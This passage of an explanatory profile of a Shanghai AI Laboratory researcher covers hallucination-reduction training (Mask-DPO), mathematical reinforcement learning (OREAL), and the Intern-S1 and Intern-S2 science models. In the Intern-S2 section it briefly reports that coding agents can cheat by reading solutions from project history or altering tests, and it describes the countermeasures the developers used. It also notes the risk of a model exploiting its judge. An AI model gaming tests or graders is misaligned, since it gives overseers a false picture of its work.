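The third paper, *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), uses the annotator to help train other models. It starts from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The model being trained writes several answers to a question, and ANAH-v2 calculates the share of correct sentences in each. The answers with the highest and lowest shares form a pair, and training makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one.

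The problem is that most answers mix true and false sentences. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its sentences, so a change in its logarithm is a sum with one term per sentence:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)} = \sum_i r_i, \qquad r_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})}{\pi_{ref}(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})}$$

Here $y$ is the answer, $s_i$ its $i$-th sentence, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_{ref}$ a copy from before training. Both probabilities also depend on the question, which the formula leaves out for brevity. Ordinary DPO pushes the whole sum up for the better answer, including the terms for its false sentences, and pushes it down for the worse answer, including the terms for its true ones. Mask-DPO removes those terms:

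$$L = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{\substack{\text{correct sentences}\\ \text{of the better answer}}} r_i \;-\; \beta\sum_{\substack{\text{false sentences}\\ \text{of the worse answer}}} r_j\Big)$$

where $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ again squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose the answer about Khayyam is the better of a pair. Ordinary DPO would make the whole answer more probable, including the invented treatise. Mask-DPO skips the second and third sentences and reinforces only the first and fourth. If the answer is the worse of the pair, Mask-DPO makes only the second and third sentences less probable. The mask covers whole sentences, so the true half of the third is treated the same way as the false half. The closing pleasantry probably counts as correct, as it does in ANAH-v2, which would raise the answer's score from one sentence in three to two in four.

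Gu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 8,046 questions and tested it on 177 others about different topics. ANAH-v2 had both chosen the training pairs and scored the test answers, so the model might have learned to score well on ANAH-v2 without becoming more accurate. They therefore added a second measure, FactScore, which counts individual facts.

| Model | Correct sentences, ANAH-v2 | Correct facts, FactScore |
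|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| The same after ordinary DPO | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| The same after Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 53.4% | 21.9% |

Both judges rank the methods in the same order, which supports the researchers' view that the model had not seriously exploited ANAH-v2. But the gain is much smaller under FactScore, and masking accounts for only about a third of it by either measure. The rest comes from ordinary preference training with ANAH-v2's labels.

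Some of the improvement may also come from answers that contain fewer facts. In another test, the models wrote biographies, a task not included in their training. The share of correct facts rose from 30.3 to 39.4 per cent, but the average number of correct facts fell from 16.8 to 12.2, while the number of incorrect ones fell from 31.6 to 15.2. FactTune, an earlier method based on DPO, reached 38.0 per cent and kept 15.9 correct facts, so a reader who wants a full biography might prefer it.

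Variety of topics again mattered more than the number of questions on each. Training with one question on each of 2,682 topics gave a score of 69.0 per cent, while three questions on each of 894 topics gave 65.0. Gu and colleagues suggest that a model confuses topics that lie close together in its internal representation, so correcting one also helps its neighbours. To test this, they split the training topics in half by their closeness to the test topics in Llama's internal representation. Llama scored 73.4 per cent after training on the closer half and 68.9 per cent after training on the other. When they split the topics at random, the scores differed by about half a point.

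### Scalable oversight

Gu and colleagues presented ANAH-v2 as a contribution to scalable oversight, the supervision of AI output that people cannot fully check themselves. A person typically needed 20 minutes to check one answer, so checking all 196,930 answers in the final dataset would have taken more than 65,000 hours. People could still have judged each answer using the document, so the work does not address the harder case in which no person can tell whether an answer is right.

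Zhang does not explain on his homepage why he pairs scalable oversight with self-improvement, but the hallucination papers show how closely related the two can be. Gu and colleagues use "self-improvement" to mean improving language models with supervision from language models. ANAH-v2 does this by learning from its own labels, and Mask-DPO uses the same labels to train another model.

In related work, models learn to criticise answers in words. *CriticEval* (2024) introduces a benchmark for this skill. *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (2024), with Tian Lan as first author and Zhang as second, describes a 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 model trained on feedback from several models. It scored 75.7 on another critique benchmark, close to GPT-4's 78.8.

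## Reasoning and science models, and Zhang's present position, 2025 to 2026

The hallucination papers relied on a trained annotator to decide which sentences were true, and the annotator made mistakes. Mathematics offers a more reliable signal. If a problem has a known final answer, a program can compare the model's answer with it, so a model can practise on thousands of problems without anyone marking its work. *Exploring the Limit of Outcome Reward for Learning Mathematical Reasoning* (February 2025) introduced OREAL (outcome reward-based reinforcement learning), a training method built on such checks. Zhang was one of several equal contributors to the paper and a corresponding author.

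### Credit for single tokens

Under OREAL, the model writes several solutions to each problem, and a check marks each one right or wrong. Training teaches the model to imitate the correct solutions by making them more probable, and penalizes it for drifting too far from its earlier version. The researchers proved that when rewards are only right or wrong, this imitation is enough to reach the best model the penalty allows. Training also makes the wrong solutions less probable. For these, the researchers rescale the reward, because selecting correct solutions to imitate has already shifted the balance between right and wrong examples.

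A long solution consists of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and it gets only one mark. Most of a wrong solution may be sound. OREAL therefore trains a second network to give every token a score $w_t$, in such a way that the average score predicts whether the final answer is right. The scores become weights:

$$\omega_t^+ = \max(2\sigma(w_t) - 1,\, 0), \qquad \omega_t^- = \max(1 - 2\sigma(w_t),\, 0)$$

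Here $\sigma$ has the same meaning as before, $\omega_t^+$ applies in correct solutions, and $\omega_t^-$ applies in wrong ones. A token with $\sigma(w_t) = 0.9$ has a weight of 0.8 if the solution is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Mask-DPO, from about the same time, did something similar with whole sentences, but its annotator checked each sentence against a document. OREAL's second network instead infers each token's value from final answers alone, so it may also reward habits that merely tend to occur in correct solutions.

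A 7-billion-parameter model trained with OREAL solved 94.0 per cent of the problems in MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, on the first attempt, and a 32-billion-parameter model solved 95.0 per cent. The smaller model was built from a DeepSeek model that had been trained to imitate a much larger one and already scored 92.8 per cent. On the harder AIME 2024 exam, OREAL's 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.0 per cent, below the 55.5 of the model it started from, and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 60.0, against 72.6 for DeepSeek's model of the same size. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gap is less than two problems for the smaller model, which could be chance, and nearly four for the larger one.

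### Intern-S1 and rewards from a thousand tasks

By mid-2025, openly released models had nearly caught up with closed ones in mathematics and programming but not in the natural sciences, where training data are scarcer. Shanghai AI Laboratory built Intern-S1 to narrow that gap, and described it in *Intern-S1* (2025). The model takes in text, images, molecular formulas, protein sequences and measurements over time, such as seismic recordings. It has 241 billion parameters but uses only 28 billion for each token, because it is a *mixture of experts*. Many of its layers contain parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

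The laboratory built Intern-S1 on Alibaba's Qwen3, a language model with 235 billion parameters. It added an image encoder and continued the training on 5 trillion tokens, more than half of them scientific. Filtering raised the share of scientific text in the web data for the chosen fields from about 2 per cent to more than 50 per cent. Intern-S1 also uses separate rules to split scientific strings into tokens. The letter "C" means different things in a molecule, a DNA sequence and a multiple-choice question, but ordinary language models represent it the same way in all three.

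Reinforcement learning then covered more than 1,000 kinds of task at once. InternLM2 had used one reward model for everything, with an instruction specifying which preference to apply, but Intern-S1 scores different tasks in different ways. Where an answer is easy to check, the reward comes from fixed rules, a model trained to verify answers, feedback from a simulated environment, or a combination of these. For conversation and creative writing, a reward model called POLAR estimates how far a response is from the kind wanted. This scheme, which the developers call Mixture-of-Rewards, turns each evaluation into a single number so that the same training procedure can use all of them. The developers report that Intern-S1 beat leading closed models at planning the synthesis of molecules and at predicting reaction conditions and crystal stability.

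### An agent that keeps its lemmas

*Long-horizon Reasoning Agent for Olympiad-Level Mathematical Problem Solving* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presented Intern-S1-MO, a system that addressed two problems in olympiad mathematics. Contestants must write proofs, so final answers are a poor guide to performance. A very hard problem could also need about 512,000 tokens, while leading reasoning models could usually handle 64,000 or 128,000 at a time. Zhang was again an equal contributor, one of five, and a corresponding author with Kai Chen.

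Intern-S1-MO works in rounds, with language models in three roles. A reasoner tries to solve the problem. Models that run out of room for their reasoning tend to rush to a bad answer, so the researchers trained this one to report partial progress instead. A summariser then reduces the attempt to a few lemmas, intermediate results that a longer proof can use. A verifier checks each lemma several times, and the share of checks it passes becomes its confidence score. Verified lemmas go into a library, which the reasoner receives along with the problem in the next round, so it can build on earlier results without rereading the failed attempts that led to them. Once the reasoner has written a full proof, the verifier looks for faulty steps and the reasoner revises, until the proof passes or the system reaches a limit.

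A language model does the checks, so a lemma in the library is not strictly proven. The model that checks the full proofs had an F1 score above 85 per cent on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are real. Repeating the checks reduces random mistakes but not consistent ones.

To train the system, Gao and colleagues extended OREAL from tokens to rounds. They combined many attempts at the same problem into a graph showing which lemmas led to which. A lemma's value is the average value of the lemmas that follow from it, so success at the end of a proof passes back to the early steps. The credit for round $t$ is

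$$A_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{l' \in L_{t+1}} v(l') - \max_{l \in L_t} v(l)$$

where $L_t$ is the set of lemmas from that round, $v$ is a lemma's value, $r_t$ is a small immediate reward and $\gamma$ is a discount for delay. If the best lemma of one round has a value of 0.4 and the best of the next has 0.7, then with no discount and no immediate reward the credit is 0.3. A round that produces no new lemma has no effect on training.

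Intern-S1-MO scored 26 of 35 points on the five non-geometry problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers compare this with 21 points for a human silver medallist. A silver medal that year took 28 of 42 points, so this comparison seems to assume that the medallist earned full marks for geometry. A total of 26, with no points for geometry, would have won a bronze. The result at the 2025 Chinese Mathematical Olympiad is stronger evidence, because the system entered officially, worked under the contestants' time limit and was graded by human experts. It scored 102 of 126 points, above the gold threshold of 78.

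*Achieving Olympia-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which Zhang co-wrote, describes a language model agent built for geometry. The agent suggests extra points and lines and tests its proposals with a geometry program. It solved 44 of 50 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024.

Newer models soon surpassed these results. Within half a year, *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) presented SU-01, a model built on a 30-billion-parameter base that reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO and the 2026 United States olympiad. Like Intern-S1-MO's training, SU-01's moves from checking final answers to judging whole proofs. By late 2026, AI systems had gone beyond olympiad-level mathematics and were also solving well-known open research problems.

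### One trillion parameters

*Intern-S1-Pro* (March 2026) describes a science model with one trillion parameters, four times as many as Intern-S1. The model's developers argue that science needs large models because each field has its own notation and ways of reasoning, much as a translation system needs more parameters to cover more languages.

They made the larger model by copying Intern-S1's experts and letting the copies diverge during further training. They tested which experts to copy on a 30-billion-parameter model. Giving every group copies of the experts the router had ranked highest worked slightly better than the original model, while spreading experts of all ranks across the groups lowered the score by more than 20 points. The developers suggest that highly ranked experts are the best trained, so every group needs some.

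The groups also keep the load always equal across the eight processors that hold the experts. A free choice of experts can overload one processor while others wait, so Intern-S1-Pro divides its experts into eight groups, one per processor, and picks one expert from each. With this and other changes, training was only about 20 per cent less efficient than for Intern-S1.

### Two experts merged into one model

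The next model was smaller. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), the August report on the series, mainly describes a 397-billion-parameter version meant for multi-step scientific work that uses software tools. This version beat the trillion-parameter model on seven of the nine tasks that both could do in tests of understanding scientific measurements taken over time.

Its developers thought that training one model on reasoning and tool use together would create conflicts, so they fine-tuned a single model on examples and then trained two copies of it separately. One copy became a reasoning expert through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The other became an agent expert by working in real software environments on coding, command-line and general office-like tasks.

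The reasoning expert's training used Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization (GEPO), a method that Zhang co-wrote. Cheng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization*, start from GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO has the model write a group of answers to the same question, 16 in their experiments, and measures each reward $r_i$ against the group:

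$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative $A_i$ less probable. This can go wrong because tasks differ in entropy, a measure of how varied the model's answers are. At the start of training, the average entropy per token was about 0.49 for physics and 0.81 for general knowledge. When entropy is low, the model has largely settled on one way of answering, and further rewards can fix it there too early. When entropy is high, the model is still trying many approaches, and penalties may discourage one that is partly right.

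GEPO halves the positive values in groups with low entropy and cuts the negative values to a fifth in groups with high entropy. It sets the boundaries for low and high entropy from the recent average and spread, so the tasks need no labels. The correction is gentler at low entropy because a strong one sometimes made the model's answers collapse to a very short length. On Intern-S1-mini, a small model related to Intern-S1, GEPO averaged 54.2 over 13 benchmarks, compared with 51.8 and 51.5 for two other methods of controlling entropy. Those methods ran with settings that their inventors had chosen for a different model, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

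The developers report no run without GEPO, so its contribution to the large model is unknown. They also used it with a simpler formula that subtracts the average reward of the other answers but does not divide by the spread of the rewards. Part of the theoretical case for GEPO concerns that division, so that part does not directly apply to the large model.

For the agent expert, the developers drew on public collections with about 215,000 coding and command-line tasks, and generated more automatically. Each session gets a single reward based on whether the task was done. As with OREAL's tokens, this is too coarse, because a successful session may include malformed commands or pointless repetition. Training therefore withholds or even reverses the credit for those steps. An agent can also cheat by finding the solution in a project's history or by altering the tests. To prevent this, the developers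 removed the history, kept the reference solutions and final tests out of reach, and restored the original test files before grading.

They merged the two experts by *on-policy distillation*. A third copy of the fine-tuned model, the student, first studies some answers written by both experts. It then writes its own, and the expert responsible for that kind of question rates every token:

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t)$$

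where $\pi_T(y_t)$ and $\pi_S(y_t)$ are the probabilities that the expert and the student gave to token $y_t$. If the expert gave it 60 per cent and the student 30, the value is 0.69 and the token becomes more probable. If the expert gave it 10 per cent and the student 40, the value is −1.39 and the token becomes less probable. The student thus gets feedback on every token, where reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole answer, and the feedback concerns the mistakes that it actually makes. Other developers have merged many narrow experts in this way. In early tests at Shanghai, more experts added cost but little benefit.

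### Where the models led and trailed

The developers compared Intern-S2-Preview with four open models from China and three closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The table shows some of the 25 benchmarks, and higher scores are better on all of them.

| Benchmark | Subject | Intern-S2-Preview | Best other open model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology-Instructions | DNA, RNA and protein sequences | 56.9 | 9.1 | 13.9 |
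| MP20 | Crystal structures | 67.9 | 8.4 | 16.8 |
| SciReasoner | Scientific reasoning | 64.0 | 51.7 | 61.2 |
| MolecularIQ | Molecular structures | 61.5 | 60.9 | 76.4 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | Short factual questions | 69.9 | 54.8 | 75.6 |
| HMMT 2026 | Competition mathematics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 97.1 |
| ResearchClawBench | Research from raw data | 18.4 | 23.4 | 21.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 67.4 | 77.9 | 84.6 |

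Intern-S2-Preview came first on five of the 25, all text-based science tasks, and was the best open model on eight more. Its largest leads need some caution. General models scored below 20 on tasks such as predicting the coordinates of atoms in a crystal, which suggests they had little or no training on those tasks. MP20 comes with 27,136 training examples, and the laboratory used an internal version of the test. These leads are therefore better evidence that specialised training works than that the model reasons better about science. On SciReasoner, where the other models did reasonably well, Intern-S2-Preview led the best closed model by less than three points.

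Intern-S2-Preview's weakest results were on agent tasks, which the new training was meant to improve. One open competitor, GLM-5.2, beat it on all eight agent benchmarks, though by less than a point on two of them, both programming tests.

### Zhang's present position

Zhang's homepage, as archived in April 2026, gives his post as Young Research Scientist at Shanghai AI Laboratory. He has also kept a role in his old field, computer vision. The page lists him as an area chair, who oversees the reviewing of a batch of papers, for the 2026 edition of the CVPR conference. The GEPO paper of July 2026 still gives the laboratory as the only affiliation for both Zhang and Kai Chen. The Intern-S1-MO paper of December 2025 lists Dahua Lin under both the laboratory and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. The August 2026 report names all three as authors but does not give individual affiliations. None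 of these papers suggests that any of them has moved.

The August report lists about 125 authors alphabetically. Like the InternLM2 report, it does not give individual roles, so it shows only that Zhang took part. The earlier work it draws on is more informative. It applies GEPO and names T-Eval and MindSearch among the laboratory's earlier studies behind its training of agents, and Zhang co-wrote all three. The marks on the OREAL and Intern-S1-MO papers are better evidence that Zhang played a leading part, because they single out a few people from a longer list. The order of names among equal contributors means little, however. The August report cites the Intern-S1-MO paper with Yuzhe Gu first, but the paper itself lists Songyang Gao first.
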